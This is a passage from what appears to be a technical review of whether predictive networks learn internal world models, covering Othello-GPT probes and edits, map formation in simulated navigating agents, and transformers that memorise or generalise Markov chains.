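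For the second half of the task, Lin and colleagues listed the 1,036 line patterns that can make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. For three-quarters of these patterns, a single neuron in one of three later layers detects the pattern almost perfectly. Their best guess is that the whole network is a collection of independent rules, though they couldn't rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm.

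In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree for every neuron, which predicted the neuron's activity from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, trees of at most four questions explained over 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

Singh and colleagues then silenced the neurons that responded to one line pattern. If the trees were right, the network should stop predicting a move that this pattern made legal but keep predicting the same move when a different pattern made it legal. With the squares nearest the centre excluded, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the targeted cases and 0.8% of the control cases, so the neurons do roughly what their trees describe. But in about two-thirds of the targeted cases, the move kept at least a tenth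 of its original probability. The researchers take this to mean that other mechanisms also contribute, and they cite work on disc-flipping circuits that don't follow local rules.

Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of more than one mechanism. If the network always computed the board before the legal moves, the board should be correct at an earlier layer. But from about the thirtieth move on, the legal moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. An empty square is more likely to be legal as the board fills up, so the network may be able to use a shortcut instead of computing the board first. In some openings, the board and the legal moves were both correct at the first layer, which may be memorisation, as there are few ways to start a game. Still, editing the board also worked in late positions, cutting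 the average error from 1.99 to 0.11.

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), Mitchell treats the bag of heuristics as a reason to doubt that language models have world models. She grants that networks trained on narrow domains such as Othello show some evidence of them, but thinks there is still no strong evidence of abstract world models in language models.

### Whether local rules can add up to a board

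The two accounts are less opposed than they sound, because the 1,036 patterns together make up the exact rule for legal moves. An empty square is legal if and only if at least one of its patterns is present, and a programmer writing a legal-move checker would test the same lines.

A commenter on Lin and colleagues' post argues that an ordinary program with a few loops becomes a long series of local checks when it runs. If those checks all happened at once, they would not look like an algorithm. The commenter suggests asking whether a short description could generate the network's whole list of rules. If so, the network may be carrying out a compact algorithm in parallel.

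Reconstructing the board is harder, and the design of transformers limits how it can be done. Updating the board after each move takes up to sixty steps in a row, but Othello-GPT has eight layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed about earlier moves. Another commenter explains that when the network finishes its board for one move, it is too late to use that board for the next. The network has to work from half-finished boards, and it is reasonable to fill them in using a rule that is probably right.

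So the evidence for rules is compatible with the evidence from edits. The network's predictions can depend on a board in its activations even if the network computes that board by adding up rules tied to particular squares. The six-entry table for the Zero-One-Random process was similar, because it held only local patterns but worked on strings of any length. Unlike a general procedure, a set of rules fails in rare positions that no rule covers. Lin and colleagues suggest that such gaps explain why 0.01% of the network's predictions are illegal, but they had not examined the errors.

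In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) ran games containing an illegal move through the network. Linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, trapping nothing, and making a move that only the opponent could legally make. The researchers then built a detector that needs no labels. It measures how much the activations change from one turn to the next, because these changes tend to be smaller after an illegal move. Given one illegal and one legal move, the detector picks out the illegal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure rises to 75% with the best of eight sparse autoencoders, though picking the best of eight inflates the result.

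This is weaker evidence about rules than the edits are, because an illegal move is unlike anything the network received in training, and the network's activations could look unusual for that reason alone. Cao and colleagues leave testing whether changing the activations would produce violations to later work.

### What an edit adds to decoding, and what it leaves open

A probe can decode information that a network never uses. A successful edit shows that the network uses the edited directions, because changing them changes its output. Each Othello edit also comes with a list of moves that should appear or disappear in the output, and merely damaging the network would be very unlikely to produce those changes.

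Nobody has shown, however, that the network stores the board in one place. Li and colleagues edited five layers in a row. After the first edit, the next layer sometimes changed the square back, and repeating the edit at later layers stopped this. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers, and suggest two possible reasons: later layers may still use information from before the edit, or the network may counteract the edit. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports that editing one layer can change the predicted move, but only at certain layers, and that the network appears to start using the board about halfway through its layers.

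In their later paper on defining world models, Li and colleagues compare the network's activations to scratch paper that several layers write to and several read from. Researchers may then be able to read the board from one layer, even though controlling it takes edits at several.

An edit also shows only that the network *can* use a board written into its activations, not that it relies on that board in ordinary play, where a shortcut might give the same moves. Researchers often test for reliance by removing the direction that a probe found and measuring how much performance drops. A large drop is supposed to show that the network relies on the information, and no drop is supposed to show that it doesn't.

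### Why removing one direction doesn't test necessity

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) argues that neither conclusion follows, because the removal leaves the information in place. Suppose a network stores the same bit y in two activations, (y, y), and the probe uses the first. Removing that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can decode y perfectly from the second activation. Performance collapses if the rest of the network also uses the first activation, and doesn't change if it uses the second. The bit is still there in both cases, so the experiment tests only whether the network depends on the copy that was removed.

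Jiang checked this on small networks of five designs, including transformers and recurrent networks. The networks learned from labelled answers, so they weren't strictly predictive learners. They had to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, the combined effect of a series of permutations, or the nesting depth of brackets. After removing a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what was left. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. On the bracket task, the removal reduced the transformers' performance by close to a third, even though a new probe could decode the depth as well as before.

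A better test is to remove a direction, train a new probe, remove that probe's direction, and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance. As a control, Jiang removed the same number of random directions. On the odd-or-even and permutation tasks, removing a single direction had reduced performance above chance by at most 5%, which wrongly suggested that the networks hardly used the information. Repeated removal reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and design, while removing random directions reduced it by at most 4%.

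The better test also has limits. On the bracket task, Jiang removed 100 of the 128 directions, the maximum allowed, and the probes still performed above chance. Removing that many directions is destructive in itself: removing 100 random ones reduced the transformers' performance by 59%. In larger pretrained networks, the procedure seldom reduced the probes to chance. It also removes only what a linear probe can decode, so a network could keep the same information in a nonlinear form. In one run, the network still solved the task even though the information was no longer linearly decodable at the layer in question.

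Jiang's result doesn't undermine the Othello edits, which added a direction and produced the predicted moves, but it affects what we can conclude from silencing parts of that network. When Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for a pattern, the move kept some of its probability. The information could have survived in other neurons, so this doesn't show that the network can do without it. To test whether Othello-GPT needs its internal board state, researchers would have to remove every linear trace of it and check with a new probe that none was left.

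## Simulated agents that predict what they will sense next

A simulated agent usually senses only what is in front of it. Because different places can look alike, a single observation doesn't always determine the agent's position in the way that a list of Othello moves determines the board. The agent's next observation depends on its position, heading and movement. An agent that learns only to predict that observation may therefore need to track its position, even though its data contain no coordinates.

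Many of these experiments come from neuroscience. The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. Researchers want to know whether learning to predict could produce such cells, and whether the cells would together form a map.

### A card game on a hidden grid

*Predictive learning as a network mechanism for extracting low-dimensional latent space representations* (Recanatesi, Farrell and colleagues, 2021) starts with a card game. The game has 25 states arranged in a grid, and each state shows its own random set of five cards, so the cards give no hint of which states are neighbours. At each step the agent moves north, south, east or west, or stays put. A small network receives the current cards and the move, and learns to predict the next cards.

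There are 125 combinations of state and move. The network could learn a separate answer for each, like a lookup table, or it could place the states on an internal grid and treat each move as a step across it. Both methods predict perfectly. Recanatesi and colleagues plotted the network's activations for all 125 combinations along the directions in which the activations varied most. The points formed a grid after training but not before.

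The network adds a vector for the current state to a vector for the move, then passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Suppose state t lies directly north of state s. Moving north from s and staying at t both lead to t, so they call for the same prediction. If the activations are also the same in both cases, then

w(s) + w(north) = w(t) + w(stay)

w(t) − w(s) = w(north) − w(stay)

The right-hand side of the second line is the same for every starting state, so the difference between a state's vector and its northern neighbour's always has the same size and direction. The same holds for the other directions of movement, so the vectors form a grid.

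A low prediction error doesn't require the network to use the same activations for two inputs that have the same answer, because an output layer can translate different activations into the same cards. Recanatesi and colleagues nevertheless found that the activations for such inputs were nearly identical in all their simulations. The grid therefore comes both from the prediction task and from training's tendency to merge inputs that have the same answer.

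The network learned a distorted version of the grid even without the moves as input, because the order in which card sets appear reflects which states are neighbours.

### From cards to a square arena

The second task was closer to real navigation. An agent wandered at random through an arena with coloured walls, divided into 64 by 64 locations. Five sensors, spread over a 90-degree field of view, measured the colour and distance of the wall ahead. A recurrent network received these readings and the agent's moves, and learned to predict the next readings.

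Individual units came to be active when the agent was in particular parts of the arena, much like place cells. When Recanatesi and colleagues trained the same network on the same sequences to reproduce the *current* readings, its units didn't appear to develop this tuning. Only the training target had changed, so it must explain the difference. A decoder could also read the agent's coordinates from the predictive network's activations, and its errors were roughly symmetrical around the next time step, not the present one.

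However, the agent's moves were directions on the map, such as north-east, rather than turns relative to its heading. The network therefore received part of the compass information that a real animal has to work out.

### Maps from images alone

Gornet and Thomson (2023), in *Automated construction of cognitive maps with visual predictive coding*, removed this help by giving the network only the images an agent saw as it moved, without its moves, coordinates or headings. The agent walked between random points in a world of 40 by 65 units, built in the video game Minecraft, with a cave, a forest and a river with a bridge. The network encoded each image with a standard image-processing network, combined the past images using attention, and learned to predict the next image by reducing the squared error.

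They then trained a second network to decode the agent's position from the first network's activations. Its average error was 5.04 units, about the same as the 4.98 produced by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 4 units to the true coordinates. The activations thus encoded the agent's approximate position.

As a control, Gornet and Thomson trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a single image and reconstructs it. They also measured how much information the distance between two activation vectors gives about the distance between the corresponding places.

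| Measure | Predictor | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Position error that 80% of samples stay below (units) | 7.3 | 13.1 |
| Information about physical distance (bits) | 0.627 | 0.227 |

The contrast was sharper in a circular corridor of five rooms, coloured red, green, red, blue and yellow. The two red rooms looked identical. The autoencoder's activations didn't distinguish them, while the predictor's gave the agent's position with an average error of only 0.071 units.

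Gornet and Thomson conclude that predictive coding is *necessary* for recovering a map in such places, and prove that no function of a single image can separate two places that look the same. The proof shows that a network needs memory of earlier images, but not that it needs to predict. Their predictor received a sequence of images and their autoencoder received one at a time, so a network that reconstructed the current image from a sequence might have separated the red rooms too. Recanatesi and colleagues' control is fairer in this respect because both networks received the sequence.

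Gornet and Thomson also analyse the task mathematically. An ideal predictor weights each path the agent could have taken by how well that path fits the images so far, infers where the agent is likely to go next, and predicts what it would see there. This is belief updating again, with position and heading as the hidden state. The analysis shows that a network could predict by using a map, but it doesn't rule out other ways of predicting.

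The activations depended on more than the nearest trees. Each unit responded strongly in one region, which covered about 10% of the world on average. After Gornet and Thomson removed the trees and scattered them again at random, the old and new regions still overlapped by 83%.

### Predicting several steps ahead

The neuroscientist Daniel Levenstein wanted such a network to reproduce another feature of the hippocampus, replay, in which place cells fire during sleep in sequences that resemble the animal's earlier journeys. His agent moved through a simulated grid of coloured tiles and walls and saw only the seven-by-seven block of tiles in front of it. A recurrent network received the current view and action and predicted what came next.

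In an interview for Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Replaying the past, predicting the future* (2025), Levenstein recalls that the first network developed place cells but no replay. The team was stuck until he went back to the physiology and tried predicting whole sequences. He names three conditions for a map-like representation:

- recurrent connections, so that past information affects later predictions
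- information about which way the agent is facing
- prediction several steps ahead, not just of the next moment

*Hippocampal theta sweeps are a data-efficient algorithm for cognitive map formation* (Levenstein, Efremov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the third condition, predicting sequences, arranged the activations on a continuous surface that maps the environment, which simple next-step prediction did not do. Place-like units are therefore weaker evidence of a map than they seem, because a network can have them without this larger arrangement.

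When the input stopped, the network continued to produce sequences of activity that traced paths through the environment, and the researchers could steer these sequences with a fictitious action signal. Some of the paths resembled journeys the agent had made, but others were ones it had never taken. Replaying stored sequences could not have produced these new paths.

Gornet and Thomson's network shows that the three conditions are not always necessary. It had no recurrent connections or heading input and predicted only one image ahead, yet its activations reflected distances. Attention to past images can replace recurrence, and a landmark such as the cave may reveal the heading. Their evaluation was also less demanding, since they didn't test whether the network could run its map without input.

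### Why the horizon matters

A learner's prediction horizon is how far ahead it has to predict. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, studied its effect in a setting simple enough to analyse mathematically. An agent stands at position s, one of S positions in a corridor. An action is a whole number a between −A and A, and the network must predict the position s + a. They exclude any pair of s and a that would take the agent outside the corridor.

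Each position and each action has its own input vector, with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. Nothing in the input shows that position 7 is next to position 8, or that an action of 3 is larger than an action of 2. The horizon here is A, the greatest distance the agent can move in one prediction.

The network is deep but linear, so its layers together multiply the input by a single matrix, W. Extra layers don't let it compute anything new, but they change which solution training finds.

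To measure how many dimensions the activations use, Ratzon and Barak calculate the participation ratio:

PR = (sum of variances)² / (sum of squared variances)

The variances are measured along the activations' independent directions. The ratio is 10 if ten directions have equal variance, and about 1.2 if one has 90% of the variance and another has 10%.

With a short prediction horizon A, the activations in the last hidden layer stayed disorganised. When A was half the corridor length S, they collapsed onto a curve with the positions in the right order. The horizon needed for this collapse grew in proportion to S.

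Prediction accuracy can't explain the difference. Any solution for a large A also solves the task for a smaller A, because the larger task includes the smaller one. The short-horizon network could therefore have used the same ordered layout and predicted perfectly, but it didn't learn that layout in training.

### Deep networks favour few directions

Part of the explanation is a bias in training. Suppose a network can classify every example correctly. Earlier theoretical work shows that gradient descent then tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, among those that score the right answer above every other answer by a fixed margin. In a one-layer network, the size of the weights is the sum of the squared singular values of W. (Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its independent directions.) In a network with L layers, the quantity that training keeps small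 is instead

(σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …)^(L/2)

where each σ is a singular value of W. Compare a matrix with singular values 5 and 0 with one that has 3 and 4. With one layer they cost the same, since 5² = 3² + 4² = 25. With ten layers the exponent inside the brackets is 0.2, and the sums are 1.38 and 2.57. The deep network therefore favours the matrix that uses one direction, even at the price of a smaller margin between right and wrong answers. In Ratzon and Barak's experiments, deeper networks did have both fewer effective dimensions and smaller margins.

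This bias helps only if a few directions are enough to solve the task, which depends on the horizon. Ratzon and Barak examine the matrix that best predicts the targets by ordinary least squares. Apart from a constant, its row for each position gives equal weight to every position the agent can reach from there. With A = 1, positions 40 and 42 share only one of their three reachable positions, so their rows have little in common. With A = 25, they share 49 of 51, so the rows change slowly along the corridor and a few directions capture most of the matrix. The leading direction converts the position and the action into ordinary numbers and adds them.

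Ratzon and Barak couldn't prove this for the corridor, but they derived a formula for a ring, where the last position is next to the first. Their simplest estimate of the matrix's dimensionality is

PR = S³ / [(2A + 1)(S² + 2AS + S − 4A² − 4A − 1)]

For S = 100 and A = 1, this is 1,000,000 / (3 × 10,291), or about 32. For A = 25, it is 1,000,000 / (51 × 12,499), or about 1.6.

| Largest action, A | Estimate for S = 100 | Estimate for S = 200 |
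|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.4 | 65.7 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 17.3 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 3.3 |

A ring of 200 positions needs A = 50 to reach 1.6. Doubling the environment thus requires doubling the horizon, as in the experiments.

These numbers are for the least-squares matrix, not a trained network. The simple formula also gives results that are too low at long horizons, because it sums positive and negative values that partly cancel. Ratzon and Barak's more exact formula uses squared values and gives about 47 for A = 1 and 3.6 for A = 25. The fall is similar, but the matrix never quite shrinks to a single direction.

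A longer horizon also increases how much a network would have to memorise. In a corridor of 100 positions, a lookup table needs 298 entries for A = 1 and 4,450 for A = 25, while the rule "add the action to the position" stays the same length. Ratzon and Barak suggest that longer horizons favour structured solutions in general by widening this gap.

### Beyond the corridor

A longer horizon also gives the network more training pairs, which might explain the result. Ratzon and Barak controlled for this by training every network on the same number of samples. They used a continuous version with four rooms, in which observations changed smoothly within each room and jumped at each doorway. With short moves, the activations mirrored the similarity of the observations within each room. With long moves, the activations joined the four rooms into one continuous line.

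A single large action may not be equivalent to looking many steps ahead, so Ratzon and Barak also trained a linear recurrent network on a corridor of 30 positions with steps of −1, 0 or 1. The network received the starting position and then only the actions, and had to predict the position after every step. Again, the leading direction of its weights corresponded to position only when the sequences were long.

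Two experiments tested combinations that the networks had never trained on, which a lookup table couldn't handle. In one, a network received a picture of a handwritten digit and a number to add, and had to generate a picture of the result. Across 3,000 trained networks, those with longer horizons did better on held-out combinations, though results varied widely. This network was trained to generate pictures that a second network would classify as real, so it wasn't strictly minimising prediction error. In the other experiment, the positions formed a branching tree, and accuracy on held-out cases rose with the horizon and the depth of the network.

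A longer prediction horizon isn't always better, however. Ratzon and Barak also trained predictive coding networks, which learn from local prediction errors in a more biologically realistic way. In a corridor with 30 positions, the dimensionality of the activations was lowest at a horizon of about half the corridor and rose again at longer horizons. All 290 networks in this experiment predicted their training data perfectly, so these differences didn't show up in their training accuracy. Ratzon and Barak found such an optimum in several settings but don't explain it.

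### What exploration adds

A long horizon doesn't help with places the agent never visits. In *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on different kinds of behaviour. Their maze was a branching tree with 127 nodes, based on a real maze in which thirsty mice could find water at one end point. At each node the agent could go left, right or back. The model received the current node and the intended move, and predicted the next node and the probability of a reward there.

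A single number, p, controlled the agent's behaviour. While exploring, the agent favoured the moves that the model predicted would yield the most information. At each exploring step, it switched to reward seeking with probability p. It then followed its predicted rewards until it found the water, after which it had to explore for seven steps.

Agents that only explored learned the maze's transitions best. Agents with p between about 0.025 and 0.05 reached the water fastest. Higher values of p made agents slower because they followed an incomplete map of rewards and seldom saw the places that would have corrected it.

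Shilova and colleagues measured three properties of the internal vector from which the model predicts the next transition:

- whether the vectors along a path follow the order of depth in the maze
- whether moves towards the entrance and moves away from it occupy separate regions
- how directly the vectors travel from the start of a path to its end

Agents that explored more scored better on all three, averaged over 30 runs. Every agent had the same network, loss and maze, so the difference came from the data their own behaviour produced.

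This is good evidence that exploration matters, but weaker evidence about prediction alone, because the model also learns to predict rewards. Agents that seek rewards find them more often, which may change how the reward part of the loss shapes the vectors. The second measure also partly reflects an input, because "back" always leads towards the entrance and the other two moves always lead away.

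The team then trained a separate copy of the model on the recorded path of each real mouse. Models trained on the paths of mice that spread their visits more evenly over the maze produced better-ordered vectors. This is only a correlation, and the vectors come from the models, not from recordings of the mice's brains.

Random movement doesn't guarantee good coverage of an environment. In *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision* (Fang, 2026), an agent acted at random in four rooms joined by narrow doorways. It spent less than 3% of its steps outside the first room, and a probe for its heading never scored above 30%, when guessing would score 25%.

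### Predicting internal vectors instead of observations

Fang's model also differed from most of the others in what it predicted. A network that predicts images has to account for every visible detail, so some researchers instead train networks to predict their own next internal vector, or latent. Teoh and colleagues added a latent-prediction loss to ordinary token prediction. Used alone, this loss allows collapse, the trivial solution in Hong's second counterexample, where the latent never changes.

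Fang's main experiment took place in an empty room, where the agent acted at random and saw a seven-by-seven block of the grid. The loss was

loss = squared error in the next latent + β × (departure from a standard bell curve)

The second term applies to the distribution of latents that the encoder produces for each view, and β sets its weight. With β at 0.001, a linear probe identified the agent's heading 64.7% of the time, compared with 54.7% for an untrained encoder. For position, Fang measured the correlation between the similarity of two latents and the closeness of the two places. It was 0.144, compared with 0.029 for the untrained encoder.

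Training thus added only a little. An untrained network already achieved most of the heading score, and a correlation of 0.144 is far too weak to indicate a map. The encoder also processes one view at a time with no memory, so it can't tell apart two places that look identical.

With β at 0.1, the model's latents became identical, and the heading score fell to 26.8%, close to guessing. Fang argues that prediction and spatial structure failed together because both depend on the geometry of the room. But an encoder that collapses in this way loses all information, so the experiment doesn't show that geometry is the reason, as Fang acknowledges.

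The milder setting may also have been collapsing, only more slowly, since the average distance between latents fell by 93% during training. Neither term of the loss rewards the encoder for keeping different views apart. The bell-curve term is smallest when every view produces the same distribution, and identical latents are also easy to predict.

### Which features survive

Other methods put the penalty on the distribution of latents over *all* observations. An encoder that always produces the same vector then has a high loss, which prevents complete collapse. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a design proposed by Yann LeCun, usually works this way. But the encoder still influences its own target, whereas the data fix the target when a network predicts observations. A JEPA can therefore lower its loss by leaving out whatever is hard to predict, if the latent can encode something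 easier instead.

*Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) reviews several cases. In one, a model trained on the video game Pong encoded the slowly changing score but suppressed the fast-moving ball. In another, a small pattern added to the images took over most of the latent representation when it stayed fixed within each sequence, but not when it changed at random. In a third, a random cue was barely decodable even though it determined which action would earn a reward.

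These cases suggest that a JEPA drops unpredictable features, but Levy and colleagues argue that it can keep an unpredictable feature that helps predict others. For example, a traffic light's next colour may be random, but its current colour shows whether a waiting cyclist will ride. They prove that, among the sets of features that fit the latent, an ideally trained JEPA keeps the set whose current values carry the most information about that set's next values.

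The test used sequences of pictures, each showing two images and a red or green light. At each step one image stayed and a new one replaced the other. With probability q the light determined which image changed, and otherwise the choice was random. The light's next colour was always random, with red and green equally likely. The latent had only three numbers, so it couldn't hold everything.

As q increased, a probe could decode the light more accurately, although the light remained just as unpredictable. At q = 0.5, the light indicates the correct image 75% of the time, which provides about 0.19 bits of information about which image will change. At q = 1, it provides a full bit. The light competes for space in the agent's representation with features of the images, which are also partly unpredictable, so the light doesn't have to be predictable for the agent to represent it.

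The latent can also represent a feature less well when nothing about that feature has changed. In a second experiment, each picture contained two independent pairs of images. Making one pair more predictable made that pair easier to decode and the other harder. In a third experiment, Levy and colleagues enlarged one group of related images from two to sixteen while keeping it equally predictable on average. The latent could no longer represent the group well, and a competing pair became easier to decode.

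Levy and colleagues also gave the predictor one of the images as an extra input, much as other models receive an action. In most settings, this improved the decoding of the image that the extra input helped to predict. If actions work the same way, an agent that predicts its own latents will favour the parts of the world that it can affect. Levy and colleagues didn't test this with real actions, and their theory doesn't explain some of the changes for the other images.

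### How much spatial information the agent receives

A network can seem to have discovered space when its inputs or targets already contain spatial information. The experiments differ considerably in how much of this information they include.

| Experiment | Input | Target | Spatial information supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recanatesi and colleagues, cards | Cards and move | Next cards | Compass direction of each move |
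| Recanatesi and colleagues, arena | Wall colours, wall distances and move | Next readings | Compass direction and wall distances |
| Gornet and Thomson | Images | Next image | None beyond the images |
| Levenstein and colleagues | View, action and heading | Sequence of views | Heading |
| Ratzon and Barak, corridor | Position label and action label | New position label | Identity of each position |
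| Shilova and colleagues | Node label and move | Next node and reward | Identity of each node |
| Fang | View and action | Own next latent | None beyond the view |

Gornet and Thomson's experiment gives the network the least help, but images bring a difficulty of their own. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) points out that adjacent locations produce similar sensory experience. Nearby places may then have similar activations partly because they look alike. (That model predicts its next observation from sensation and movement. It develops place-like units in one part and, in another, units like the brain's grid cells, which fire at regular intervals across space.)

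The card game and the corridor avoid this problem because neighbouring states don't have similar inputs, so any order in the activations has to come from the transitions. These experiments therefore best isolate the effect of prediction on the layout of a map. They don't show how a network could infer its location, because each input already identifies the current state.

In some work, the prediction target includes the agent's location. In *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network to track an agent's position from its velocity, and found units that resembled grid cells. The network learned to predict the activity of simulated place cells and heading cells, which the researchers had computed from the agent's true position and heading, although they describe this as learning without explicit spatial supervision. *Self-motion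 as a structural prior* (2025) uses one output to predict the next image and another to predict relative position in place-cell form. Neither result shows what sensory prediction alone would produce.

The network's design can also help. *MapFormer* (2025) is based on the view that a model needs a suitable built-in structure to form a map. The model predicts the next token in a stream that mixes moves with observations from a grid, without labels showing which tokens are moves. Accuracy is measured only when the agent returns to a place it has already visited, because no other observation can be predicted with certainty. To pass this test, the network has to build the map from the current sequence rather than store one layout in its parameters, as it could in the card game or the corridor.

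## Experiments that vary the number of training sources and the length of training

Whether a network stores its training sources or works out each one from the current sequence may depend on how many sources it trains on. To test this, researchers keep the network's design fixed, vary the number of sources or the length of training, and compare the network's predictions with those of two ideal predictors. The ideal memoriser has an exact description of every training source, like the learner that stored its two urns. The ideal generaliser works from the current sequence, as the learner that counts does. Their predictions differ on new sources, so the network's predictions on those sources can show which of the two it resembles, which probes could not do.

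### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

Gibson and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from K Markov chains over ten symbols. Each chain has a transition table, which gives the probability of each next symbol after each current one. The researchers drew the K tables at random before training and kept them fixed. In the main experiments, K ranged from 8 to 1,024. The transformers had two layers, each with one attention head followed by a small feedforward network, and received sequences of up to 256 symbols.

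A predictor can memorise or generalise, and it can do either using the frequencies of single symbols or of neighbouring pairs. That gives four strategies:

- 1-Gen predicts each symbol according to how often it has occurred so far, whatever the current symbol is.
- 2-Gen predicts each symbol according to how often it has followed the current one.
- 1-Mem infers from the single-symbol frequencies which training chain produced the sequence, then predicts from that chain's stored table.
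- 2-Mem also predicts from a stored table, but infers the chain from the pairs.

For current symbol i and next symbol j, the two pair-based strategies are

2-Gen: p(j | i) = (times j has followed i + 1) / (times any symbol has followed i + 10)

2-Mem: p(j | i) = w₁T₁(i → j) + w₂T₂(i → j) + … + w_K T_K(i → j)

Here Tₖ is the table of chain k, and wₖ is the probability, by Bayes' rule, that chain k produced the sequence.

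An example with two symbols, A and B, and two training chains shows how the strategies differ. The "sticky" chain repeats its current symbol with probability 0.8, and the "switching" chain changes symbol with probability 0.8. Suppose the sticky chain produces AAABB, which contains three repeats and one change. The probability of this sequence is proportional to 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024 under the sticky chain and 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064 under the switching chain. The odds are therefore 16 to 1 in favour of the sticky chain, and 2-Mem predicts another B with probability 16/17 × 0.8 + 1/17 × 0.2, or 0.76. 2-Gen uses only the symbols that followed earlier Bs in the sequence. There is one earlier B, and it was followed by another B, so 2-Gen predicts B with probability (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 2/3. The denominator adds 2 instead of 10 because there are only two symbols.

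| Strategy | Probability of another B after AAABB |
|---|---|
| True value (sticky chain) | 0.80 |
| 2-Mem | 0.76 |
| 2-Gen | 0.67 |
| 1-Mem | 0.50 |
| 1-Gen | 0.43 |

1-Mem does badly because both chains produce A and B equally often in the long run, so single-symbol frequencies can't distinguish them.

On new chains, 2-Mem fails in the same way as the learner with two stored urns. Suppose a new chain emits A with probability 0.8 whatever came before. This chain repeats its symbol 68% of the time, so the sticky chain fits it best. 2-Mem therefore keeps predicting that B follows B with probability 0.8, when the true probability is 0.2.

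On the training chains, memorising keeps its advantage until sequences are very long. In calculations with 128 chains, Gibson and colleagues found that 2-Mem came close to its best performance after about 100 symbols. 2-Gen needed roughly 10,000 symbols to perform comparably, far more than the network ever received in one sequence.

### Which strategy appears when

To identify the network's strategy at each point in training, Gibson and colleagues measured how far its predictions were from those of each ideal predictor, averaged over sequences from training chains and from new ones. The network nearly always stayed close to one of the four. It started with 1-Gen, and what followed depended on K:

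- Below about 94 chains, it moved to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem, and it never learned to predict new chains well.
- Above about 94 chains, it switched abruptly to 2-Gen. With enough further training it drifted to 2-Mem and lost its ability to predict new chains.
- Above an estimated 7,000 chains, it should stay with 2-Gen however long training lasts.

In the middle range, the result of a generalisation test therefore depends on when in training it is run. The loss on training chains keeps falling while the loss on new chains rises, so the training loss alone does not show that generalisation is getting worse.

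### The circuits behind the strategies

The researchers also traced how the network carries out each strategy. They replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the predictions changed. In 1-Gen, the first attention head averages over all earlier positions to get the symbol frequencies, and the first feedforward network turns these into a prediction. 1-Mem uses the same average but combines it with the current symbol, and both feedforward networks help retrieve the stored table.

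Both pair-based strategies begin with an attention head that attends to the previous position, so that each position holds a pair of neighbouring symbols. They differ in the second layer, where the attention head for 2-Gen finds earlier positions whose preceding symbol matches the current one and reads the symbols there. If the current symbol is B, it collects the symbols that have followed B so far. This circuit is a statistical induction head, a version of a circuit that researchers had already found in large language models.

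For 2-Mem, the second head doesn't search for matches. The first feedforward network converts every pair into a vector, and the second head averages these vectors over the sequence:

φ = average of λ(previous symbol, symbol) over all positions so far

Gibson and colleagues call φ the task vector. The second feedforward network uses φ and the current symbol to make the prediction. λ must be nonlinear. If it only added a vector for the first symbol to a vector for the second, the average would depend on single-symbol frequencies alone and lose the information about pairs.

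These diagrams fit some networks better than others. With 64 or 128 chains, a network restricted to the traced 2-Mem circuit performed poorly, and restoring further connections improved it only gradually. The task vector still worked as described in those networks, and a direct test supports this account of its role. When the researchers took the task vector from one chain's sequence and inserted it into the network as it processed a sequence from another chain, the network predicted from the first chain's table, applied to the second sequence's current symbol.

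### Why this memorising is not rote

A program generated new sequences for every training step, and with 10²⁵⁶ possible strings of 256 symbols, a sequence would almost never come up again. Memorising sequences would therefore have been useless, and the network stores the chains instead.

The contents of the task vector support this reading. Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders to recover from it which chain produced the sequence and how often each pair had occurred. As a baseline, they decoded each of these from vectors optimised for the other purpose. When K was small enough, the chain was easier to decode from the task vector than from the baseline vectors, but the pair frequencies never were. The task vector thus encodes something close to a belief state, with the identity of the chain as the hidden state.

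Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, call the label "memorising" misleading for this reason and prefer "specialised". Their term is better, but it could understate the failure on new sources. In one of their experiments, a network that had specialised in 32 sources predicted new ones worse than a uniform guess would have.

The type of circuit doesn't determine whether a model generalises or memorises either. Gibson and colleagues built a reduced model containing only the parts needed for a task vector, with no induction head. When the vector was large enough to hold all the pair frequencies, the model generalised as well as 2-Gen if trained on many chains, but memorised the chains if trained on few.

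### What sets the two thresholds

Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to a race between circuits. When two circuits contribute to the same prediction, the one that does better early on gets more weight, and the other then receives a weaker training signal. A small lead can therefore decide the outcome, even if the losing circuit would have been better in the end. Adding chains slows memorisation but hardly affects how long 2-Gen takes to form. At 94 chains, right at the threshold, some of the 64 networks that differed only in their random starting values reached 2-Gen early, and the rest had not reached it after 50,000 steps.

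Two interventions confirmed that learning speed matters. Slowing the growth of attention to the previous symbol, which 2-Gen needs, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorisation, raised the threshold about tenfold. The first intervention changed neither the architecture nor the data, so the threshold of 94 isn't fixed by the chains or by what the network can represent.

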